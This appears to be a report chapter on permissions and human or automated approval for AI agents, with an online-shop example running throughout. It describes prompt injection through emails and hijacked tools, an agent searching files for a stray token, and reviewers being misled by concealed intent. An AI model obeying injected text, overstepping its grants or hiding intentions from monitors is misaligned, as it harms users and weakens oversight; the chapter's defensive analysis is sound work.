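| Recipient | Anyone | The card that paid for the order | A field the payment system defines |
| Time | Until someone cancels it | Five minutes | The token's expiry time |
| Who is acting | The manager | The refund agent, for the employee handling the complaint | The token's subject and actor |

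Someone who steals the manager's token can reprice the whole catalogue, but the most they can do with the refund token is send $50 back to a customer who has already paid, provided the payment system refuses a second refund on the same order.

The total loss may be no smaller, though. If the agent can get a new token for every order, the shop can still lose $30,000 in three hours. The narrow token removes the risk of wrong prices, but the program that issues the tokens now has to limit the total by keeping a running count and stopping at the daily budget.

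### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

With OAuth, an agent that wants a narrower token has to ask the service that issues them. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can narrow without asking anyone, by adding restrictions, called caveats, on such things as the object, the action or the time.

The design uses a mathematical function called an HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. The service starts with a secret key that it never shares:

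first signature = HMAC(secret key, token's identifier)

new signature = HMAC(previous signature, new restriction)

Suppose the shop's main agent holds a macaroon for refunds. It adds the restriction "order 4817 only", calculates a new signature and passes the macaroon to a second agent with only the new signature. The second agent can't use the macaroon without the restriction, because that would require the previous signature, which it can't calculate from the new one. When someone uses the macaroon, the payment system recalculates the chain of signatures from its secret key and then checks that the request meets every restriction.

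Because every restriction on a macaroon must hold, adding one can never expand what the token permits. If a macaroon already has a $50 limit, adding a $500 limit has no effect. A restriction can also require proof from another service, such as an abuse-detection system's approval of the request.

Macaroons have some drawbacks. Only the service that holds the secret key can check them, and anyone who obtains one can use it unless its restrictions prevent that. The main agent also keeps the wider macaroon after passing on the narrow one, so the new restriction doesn't limit an attacker who controls the main agent.

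### The confused deputy

Restrictions matter most when a program acts for several people with different rights. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive debugging information. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to that directory, which also contained the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging information, and the compiler overwrote it.

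The compiler was a deputy with two sources of authority. It was supposed to use the customer's authority to write debugging information and Tymshare's to write statistics, but it had no way to indicate which it was using. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the billing file. Checking for forbidden file names would have meant changing the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

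Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. Since the customer had no capability for the billing file, the compiler could not have written debugging information there.

AI agents recreate the problem when they have more rights than the people they serve. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee who isn't allowed to see the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access to the database for administrative work, so it provides the salaries.

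*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber-security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, describes a larger, hypothetical example. An organisation has an agent manage purchasing. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. Then an attacker takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses and sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have approved directly. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

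Here the low-risk tool became dangerous because the agent was so powerful. If each payment had required a token from an employee authorized to approve that purchase, the compromised tool would not have had one.

Giving an agent its user's full login invites this kind of misuse even if the user is entitled to do everything the login allows. Suppose the shop's manager lets an agent read the inbox with the manager's login, and a supplier's email contains an instruction to change the supplier's bank details and pay an invoice. The supplier has no right to order a payment, but the agent can make one. The model receives both the email and the manager's instructions as text, and may follow the instructions in either. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The payment system can't detect the problem from the login, because the login is the manager's.

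*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain of delegation. This would stop the salary request, because the employee isn't allowed to see salaries. It would do less about the supplier's email, because the supplier isn't in the chain and both the manager and the agent are allowed to pay invoices. A token that only allows reading the inbox would stop the payment.

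### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent can also give part of its work to another agent, known as a sub-agent. If the sub-agent receives a copy of the first agent's credential, its mistakes can do as much damage as the first agent's. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which tests a design for delegated permissions, traces many attacks to subtasks that inherit more authority than they need and keep it for too long.

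*AgentCap* (2026) describes another design, in which authority can only shrink as agents pass it on. If the shop's main agent may refund up to $50, it can give a sub-agent a token for refunds of up to $20. The system rejects a request for $60 as malformed. Each agent signs the token it passes on. When the sub-agent uses its token, the system checks every link back to the original, including the signatures, the limits and whether anyone has cancelled a link. Other rules determine which types of agent may delegate to each other and how long the chain can be.

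To enforce this, the system must be able to tell which of two permissions is narrower. That is easy for limits of $20 and $50, but Lodderstedt and colleagues note that there is no standard way to compare two detailed permissions, because each service defines what its own fields mean. Permission to write may include permission to read on one service but not on another. Macaroons avoid the comparison because a holder can only add restrictions.

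Sub-agents can together exceed the main agent's budget even when each one's token has a smaller limit. Suppose the main agent can issue $5,000 in refunds a day and gives each of ten sub-agents a token with a daily limit of $4,000. Together, the sub-agents could issue $40,000 in refunds a day. To prevent this, either the main agent has to divide its budget among them, or the payment system has to count all their refunds against its $5,000 limit.

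Sub-agents may keep running after their supervisor has shut down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls these "orphaned instances" and recommends that any change in permissions interrupt agents in the middle of a task. Ordinary token exchange doesn't guarantee this, because under RFC 8693, cancelling the original token need not cancel the tokens that agents obtained with it. A token can list all the earlier agents in the delegation chain, but under the standard, services must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. The list helps investigators after an incident, but it doesn't reduce the permissions passed from one agent to the next.

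An agent can also get around its own limits by starting a sub-agent with permissions it lacks. The Five Eyes guidance would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. It would allow them to delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

### Rules for agents

Standards bodies are adapting the older mechanisms to agents. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) build on OAuth. Since June 2025, they have required a tool server to accept only tokens meant for that server and forbidden it to pass a user's token to another service. This prevents one form of the confused deputy problem, in which a server uses someone's token where that person never agreed to its use.

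Railway's own MCP server, for example, has the user log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent may reach, according to Abdelwahab. The tokens are short-lived, and the agent doesn't need to keep one in a file. The server offers only a fixed set of tools, but an agent can still misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project, so Abdelwahab's claim that this stops an agent from going rogue is too strong.

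NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 on how organisations could identify and authorise software and AI agents using existing standards such as OAuth. Companies do not yet have a consistent way to record that an agent is acting for a person when a request passes between organisations. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a common format based on the actor field in RFC 8693.

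*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying an AI agent's permissions to its current task rather than to its permanent identity. The agent would need new authorization for anything outside the task, and its permissions would change as the task developed.

Permissions can also go out of date between approval and execution. Shajari's system recalculates an agent's authority when the evidence behind it changes, and numbers each version. In one example, the system approves a trade under version 41 and puts it in a queue. Before the trade goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. An ordinary queue might still send the trade, but here a checkpoint in front of the broker rejects it because it has the old version number. The system then has to approve the trade again under the new limit.

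Shajari tested this with one set of trading rules and a simulated broker. The tests show that the software can reject outdated approvals, but not that it would prevent losses in a real market. The system also responds only to changes that someone has arranged to measure.

### Predicting what a task needs

Issuing a narrow token requires knowing which permissions a task needs, which is often unclear until the agent has chosen how to do it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that different plans for the same task can need different permissions. Suppose the shop asks its agent why a parcel is late. The agent could look up one tracking number, or download a week of orders and search them. The second plan needs access to every customer's address, so a reviewer who sees only that plan may conclude that the task needs it too.

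Agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that can do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that, in a test of 544 scenarios, six of eleven agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. It suggests that agents should consider, while planning, the permissions each plan would require.

When a task needs more access than the agent has, the agent must stop and ask for it. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), another draft standard, would let a service that refuses a request describe the missing permission, which the agent could then request. This would make narrow tokens less frustrating to use. But if a program automatically grants whatever the agent requests, the agent effectively has a broad token.

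Narrow tokens also take work to maintain. The average application in Yeboah-Duako and Datta's sample had hundreds of permissions it didn't need, even though an ordinary program's needs are fairly predictable. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies give people permissions by role because nobody could reissue them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when someone assigns the task. The paper finds this feasible but not yet ready for general use.

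Working out permissions from text gives attackers another opening. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt could request more access than the user intended. It also recommends judging such systems by how many attacks they stop, how often they refuse legitimate requests, how much delay they cause and how much they ask of users.

The task-based evaluation also argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. PocketOS shows the weakness in this argument, because nobody gave the agent the domain token for its task, but it looked for a token and found one left in a file. A company that issues narrow tokens therefore also has to remove old broad ones from places its agents can read, or run the agents in a sandbox without those old tokens.

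### The right token, used badly

A token with exactly the right permissions can still do harm. The refund token in the table allows a $50 refund on order 4817 whether or not the customer's parcel arrived. *SkillScope* (2026) notes that the same action, even with the same tool, can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another.

*DelegateGuard* proves that this limit also applies to data leaks. Its permission checks can stop an agent from sending data to an unauthorised destination, gaining extra authority, or reusing a cancelled token. But no check that ignores the content and quantity of data can prevent a leak to an authorised destination that outsiders can observe. The shop's agent could therefore leak customers' addresses to a supplier it is allowed to email. Limiting the agent to one supplier reduces the number of people who could receive the addresses, but preventing the leak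 still requires a person or program to read the email before it goes out.

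## Human approval and automated review

When an agent's permissions allow a harmful action, an approval gate is the last chance to prevent it. Developers who add a gate assume that the reviewer will usually refuse dangerous actions. The gate's value therefore depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. If the catch rate is only 10%, the gate's main effect is to delay harmless actions.

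After approving fifty harmless requests from an agent, a developer may stop reading them and approve a command to erase the customer database, which they would probably have refused if they had read it. Researchers call this decline in attention approval fatigue. Claude Code is the best-documented case because Anthropic has published catch rates both for people and for auto mode, a feature that reviews the agent's actions in their place.

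### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester decided. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

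Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

Adding human approval to auto mode would hardly have helped in this experiment. Auto mode allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%. Using both would be much safer than using either if people and software made different mistakes.

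Anthropic began making auto mode the default a week after it published these results. By 12 November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Prompts, plans and real sessions

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic contrasts it with the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which users reject 39% of the time, so the same people evidently do object when they have something to think about.

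People who reject a plan may not be looking for danger, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. If people reject plans for similar reasons, the 39% figure is stronger evidence that they care about the work than that they would spot a harmful step.

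Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules let any program in a language such as Python run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effects clear.

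Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from users who had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety system had flagged all of them. A model rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how harmful it was, from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

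This comparison involves real systems, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged more harmless sessions from one group, that group's rate of serious harm would look lower than it was.

### What auto mode reviews

Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three groups. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes them:

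1. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter. Auto mode ignores broad rules that would let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action. This group includes shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the creation of sub-agents.

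The classifier applies more than twenty rules about what to block. Some cover destructive actions, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, and others cover crossing trust boundaries, such as sending data to a service the user never mentioned. By default, the classifier treats only the project's own repository as trusted, but a company can add its other systems to the trusted list.

It also considers what the user authorised. Anything the agent decides to do by itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks the running job with the most similar name, auto mode should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else. It should also stop an agent that fails to log in and starts searching files for another token, which is close to what the PocketOS agent did.

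The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't mislead the classifier, and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page don't reach it. But the classifier also has less information about the systems involved. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it treats a code repository as private unless the address or something else it can read, such as the user's own message, indicates otherwise. If the agent looks up whether the repository is public, the classifier doesn't receive the answer, which could determine whether an upload is routine or a leak.

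To save time, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, and Anthropic tuned it to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action at more length and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both on real tool calls by its employees, on real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

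| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (of 52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage would have stopped. A company that cared only about catching dangerous actions could use the first stage alone, but that stage would block about one in twelve harmless actions, and people would probably turn it off.

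When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

### Consent that doesn't cover the damage

The 17% figure means auto mode missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

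In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite work that others share. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier. The classifier found something that looked like consent and didn't check whether it covered everything the action could affect. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good.

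The online shop could easily have this problem. The owner might ask the agent to tidy up old customer records, and the agent might propose deleting the records of everyone who hasn't ordered for a year. The request is related to the deletion but doesn't authorise it. The owner is better placed to notice this than an automated reviewer, because the owner knows what the request meant, but only if they read the proposal before approving it.

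Under the current rules, a user can override most blocks, but only by describing the exact action. For example, a user who wants a force-push must ask for one, because a request for a cleanup isn't specific enough to authorise it. Users cannot override the block on sending data to outsiders.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 server-management tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the effects or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of all the changes were edits inside the project, which auto mode's classifier does not review. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, agents often edited the files that record the system's state instead, which had much the same effect. Even among the actions the classifier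 did review, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts the 17% figure, because they made the tasks ambiguous on purpose. They also ran their test in the spring, before Anthropic's improvements. But ambiguous requests are common in ordinary work, and the test shows how much the catch rate depends on what people ask for.

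Sometimes the text of a command gives no sign that it will cause harm. In one case from *Shall We Approve?*, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with the project's own command. The command also deleted three tables, and auto mode allowed it. In the paper's 102 tasks of this kind, the harm is hidden inside a tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% with Caper, which previews each command in a sandbox.

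The researchers used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so these rates don't describe auto mode as Anthropic ships it. A better model would still struggle if nothing it could read revealed the action's effect, and so would a person looking at the same prompt. Stricter review doesn't solve the problem either. The reviewing model in Caper blocked 62% of the harmless versions of these tasks when it couldn't see the effects, compared with 1% when it could.

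### Is 13.6% typical?

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results supported a change it wanted to make. The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. A developer whose own database is at stake might well read each command more carefully. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment.

The closest independent study found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

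Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, compared with one command in a whole session. The sessions were also short, at about 11 minutes. Approval rates varied widely by action. Of the 34 people who approved every action individually, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. The share of harmful actions that people catch therefore seems to depend heavily on how often they see such actions and how easily they can recognise them.

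Developers' own accounts support the idea of fatigue, though they can't show how often reviewers catch harmful actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that 48% of the practitioners they surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. A third admitted to skimming them, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Wu and colleagues found that developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were about as likely as other developers to approve actions without a close look; 61% of them often did so for at least one type of action. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review.

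A similar drift appears in code review, which requires more thought than a permission prompt. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of it in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while leaving 22% fewer comments. The approval rate for code written by humans fell over the same period. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust, but the study did not directly measure the code's quality.

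Together, these studies make it likely that people's attention declines with repetition. They are much weaker evidence for any particular catch rate, so a company shouldn't assume that its own reviewers will stop 13.6% or 60% of dangerous actions.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI has a similar feature for its programming agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works at the company. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. When it tries to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent decides whether to allow it, based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects.

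In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The second agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, whereas with manual approval it would have asked 720 times.

The second agent also refused 90.3% of a set of artificial overeager actions that OpenAI created. This figure isn't comparable with auto mode's 83% in March, because Anthropic used real cases.

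Auto-review depends more on its sandbox than auto mode does. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, warns that the feature evaluates only actions for which Codex requests permission to cross a sandbox boundary. If the shop's only copy of its orders were inside the sandbox, Codex could delete it without any review. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that a model hiding its intentions might make a harmful request look harmless.

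In one published test, commissioned by Anthropic, the outside testing company Trajectory Labs attacked both products with prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of the difference probably comes from the models, since attacks on the Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time even when nothing reviewed their actions. Simon Willison, a programmer who has long warned about such attacks, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

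Auto mode did worse against other attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

### Asking less often

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves instead of relying on auto mode. People missed 86% of dangerous commands in one experiment, but checking a few important actions is different from clicking through hundreds of routine ones. The reviewer of a high-stakes change expects trouble, knows the system and has time to look.

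Some engineers already limit their use of auto mode when actions are riskier. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session involves live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. An engineer at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set up auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people.

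Users of Claude Code can add a rule that always requires a person's approval before certain commands run, even in auto mode. Anthropic warns that the rule applies only to commands that match it, so a rule for commands beginning with "git push" won't catch a push that the agent writes in another form. A company that needs to enforce a limit reliably has to inspect the whole command or withhold the credential.

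IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible steps, for unusual behaviour, and for anything the user has asked to approve. Requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's task, is useful because it doesn't rely on someone listing the dangerous actions in advance.

Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to make people more careful. Yan had a model screen the actions for a second group of participants, which cut the prompts from 18 to 10. These participants were still asked about all seven unwanted actions, but they blocked only 53.9% of them, no better than the people who saw every prompt. A third group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. The day was too short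 to test what happens after hundreds of prompts, but the result suggests that the content of a request matters as well as the number of requests.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most agents ask for approval by showing a raw command on a single line. IMDA advises keeping requests short and clear while including the risk. Its example is CodeBuddy, Tencent's programming agent, which explains complicated commands in plain language. Before backing up a database, for instance, CodeBuddy explains what it will save and where, and that the original will not change. The explanation helps only if it is accurate, and an agent that has misunderstood a command will explain it wrongly. For commands that can run safely in a sandbox, Caper avoids this problem by showing their observed effects.

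More information helps a reviewer only if it bears on the danger. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents on several tasks. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't look at the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden fault. They were just as confident on the tasks where they missed more faults. A request to approve a deletion should therefore show how many records it would remove and whether a separate backup exists, so the reviewer doesn't have to think to ask.

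IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the agent's plan for complex work and requiring a written reason for high-risk actions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single command, because an agent blocked from deleting a file with one command could try another. They also warn against turning repeated approvals into permanent permission, since a reviewer may keep approving out of fatigue.

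IMDA also recommends training reviewers, but awareness of the risks may not be enough. In a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 70% of those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

IMDA advises organisations to check whether reviewers are still paying attention by monitoring how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. A reviewer who approves everything within a second is probably not reading. A low rate of rejections and changes is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that reviewers are careless or that the agent rarely does anything wrong. Long response times are also ambiguous, since a reviewer may leave a prompt open while doing something else.

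Anthropic's experiment suggests a more direct measure. A company could occasionally show its reviewers fake dangerous requests that can't run, and count how many they refuse. For example, the shop might include a request to delete all its orders. If most reviewers approved it, the shop would know not to rely on its approval gate, and could instead remove the agent's ability to delete orders.

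## Rules that tie autonomy to consequence

Even if the online shop meets all four conditions behind the blast radius rule, it doesn't follow that its agent should have less freedom for actions that could do more damage. The conditions are that the shop can give its agent less freedom than the model could handle, estimate an action's damage beforehand, limit that damage with credentials, and rely on reviewers to catch some of the harmful actions that remain.

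If the conditions hold, the shop can restrict a dangerous action and prevent some harm by doing so, but the restriction may not be worth its cost. For example, if an error in a price update could cost $1 million but happens only once in ten million updates, the average loss is 10 cents per update, and paying someone $5 to check each one would waste money. But when two actions are equally likely to go wrong, equally easy to check and equally urgent, the case for reviewing the one that could do more damage is stronger. Most actions differ in several of these respects, so a company needs a way to weigh these factors together.

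### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, h the reviewer's catch rate and c the cost of a review. Without review, the average loss is p × L, which Lassiter and Bent list as a measure of an agent's risk. With review, the company still suffers the harmful actions that the reviewer misses, and it also pays for the review:

average cost with review = p × (1 − h) × L + c

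Review is therefore worthwhile when:

p × h × L > c

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) reach essentially the same condition in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a study of how to insure agents. They would intervene when the expected loss avoided is at least the extra cost of intervening. On 1,000 records of real coding work, controls chosen this way cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. The researchers wrote their own rules to assign the dollar amounts, because there is no history of insurance claims against agents yet.

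Suppose one in 10,000 of the shop's database changes is harmful, a harmful change costs $1 million, and a review costs $5. These numbers are invented, but the catch rates below come from Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Average loss prevented | Remaining loss plus cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 | $100 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | $5 | $100 |
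| Average tester | 13.6% | $13.60 | $91.40 |
| Auto mode | 89% | $89 | $16 |

The average tester's review is worth $13.60 and auto mode's is worth $89, so both justify the $5 cost. The tired tester's review only breaks even. An automated review would probably cost much less than $5, which would increase its advantage.

Now suppose the shop gives the agent a narrower credential, so that a harmful change can cost at most $10,000. The average loss falls from $100 to $1 per change without any review. That saves $99, while even a perfect reviewer would save only $95 after the cost of the review. If setting up the credential takes an engineer a day and costs $800, it pays for itself within nine changes. Once the credential is in place, review is no longer worthwhile, because even a perfect reviewer would cost $5 per change to prevent an average loss of $1.

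A poor catch rate makes review less worthwhile, but it doesn't make the action safer. With the broad credential and a tired reviewer, each change costs the shop $100 on average whether or not anyone reviews it. The shop should let the agent make such changes only if each is worth more than $100. Otherwise, it should narrow the credential or keep the agent away from the database.

The formula also treats the catch rate as fixed, although each review may leave the reviewer less attentive to the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything at first and gets worse after a certain number of reviews. When that number was 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through if the reviewer saw every action, but only 42% if the reviewer saw the riskiest 64%. This result follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, and the simulation did not involve real reviewers.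 If people do tire this way, the formula should count the harm each review does to later ones.

### Losses a company can't survive

Averages are misleading when a single loss could end the business. Suppose the shop has $300,000 in the bank and a harmful change would cost all of it. At a catch rate of 13.6%, a review prevents an average loss of $4.08, so by the formula the shop should skip the $5 review. But over 10,000 changes, the shop has a 63% chance of at least one harmful change, which would bankrupt it.

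Review at that catch rate would lower the chance of bankruptcy only to 58%, and a catch rate of 89% would still leave it at 10%. The shop needs to reduce the loss to an amount it can survive, for example by limiting what the credential allows.

A company that uses an agent could also buy insurance, which replaces a possible ruinous loss with a regular payment. Xu and colleagues set the premium at the average loss plus a charge for rare, large losses. An insurer can usually spread such losses across many customers, but not if the customers' agents all fail together. For example, a faulty update to a widely used model could cause losses at hundreds of companies on the same day.

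Some actions should be off limits however unlikely a disaster seems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends using a risk score to decide whether a permitted action needs extra approval, but never to override a fixed prohibition. The shop might forbid its agent to delete the last backup of its orders, even when the risk score is low.

### Agents, tasks and kinds of action

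Companies can apply the rule to a whole agent, to a task or to a kind of action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which is unrelated to the robot scheme with the same initials, gives each agent one tier. It places a hypothetical tool-using agent in Tier 3, "high risk", mainly because the agent reaches many systems and data could leave through it in many ways. ExxonMobil's allowed autonomy levels also apply to whole systems. A single tier is easy to audit, but it applies equally to everything the agent does.

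In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), agents get standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, but in high-stakes fields such as healthcare, their permissions depend on the current risk. Dayos's help desk tiers also tie autonomy to consequence. Such rules are harder to apply when one task includes both harmless and dangerous steps.

An agent's permissions can be set separately for each kind of action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes an approval gate in which one set of rules blocks the most dangerous actions, a second set allows the low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The designer sorts actions by their impact and reversibility. The gate blocks safe actions if the categories are too coarse, but very fine categories are a burden to maintain. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a simple version in the company's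 chat apps, where a user can let Claude read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation.

Standing rules, which users write in advance, can protect them less than approving each action as it comes up. In the first 94 usable responses to Yan's experiment, people with standing rules blocked a smaller share of unwanted activity than people who were asked to approve every action, by 25 percentage points. Only 16 people in that sample had standing rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Most of the rules only told the assistant to ask for approval, and much of the failure happened when it asked.

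### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, published in August 2026, is a detailed version of the rule for kinds of action. It is a table in which a company's security team records what its agents may do. Each row covers one workflow, such as removing fraudulent emails, and gives a separate autonomy level to each kind of action in it: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. There are five levels:

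- **L0, Manual:** a person does all the work.
- **L1, Advisory:** the agent recommends or drafts, and a person acts.
- **L2, Supervised:** the agent acts after a person approves.
- **L3, Conditional:** the agent acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- **L4, Independent:** the agent acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterwards.

In a summary for the training organisation SANS, Zeltser calls the step from L2 to L3 the biggest increase in authority, because L3 is the first level at which the agent can act without someone approving each action.

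One of Zeltser's examples is an agent that cleans up a firewall, the software that controls which traffic may enter or leave a network. The table below includes Zeltser's row for that agent and an invented row for the shop's refund agent.

| | Firewall clean-up | Refunds at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Monthly removal of unused firewall rules | Customers' refund requests |
| Autonomy | Read L4; Write L3, to turn off rules unused for 90 days; Delete L2 | Read L4; Spend L3, up to $50 a refund and $5,000 a day; Send L2 |
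| Accountable person | Network security lead | Head of customer service |
| Gate | An engineer approves each permanent removal | An employee approves larger refunds and all emails |
| Remaining risk and safeguard | The agent could turn off a rule that an application needs, so the old rule stays available | The agent could waste the daily budget, which the payment system enforces |
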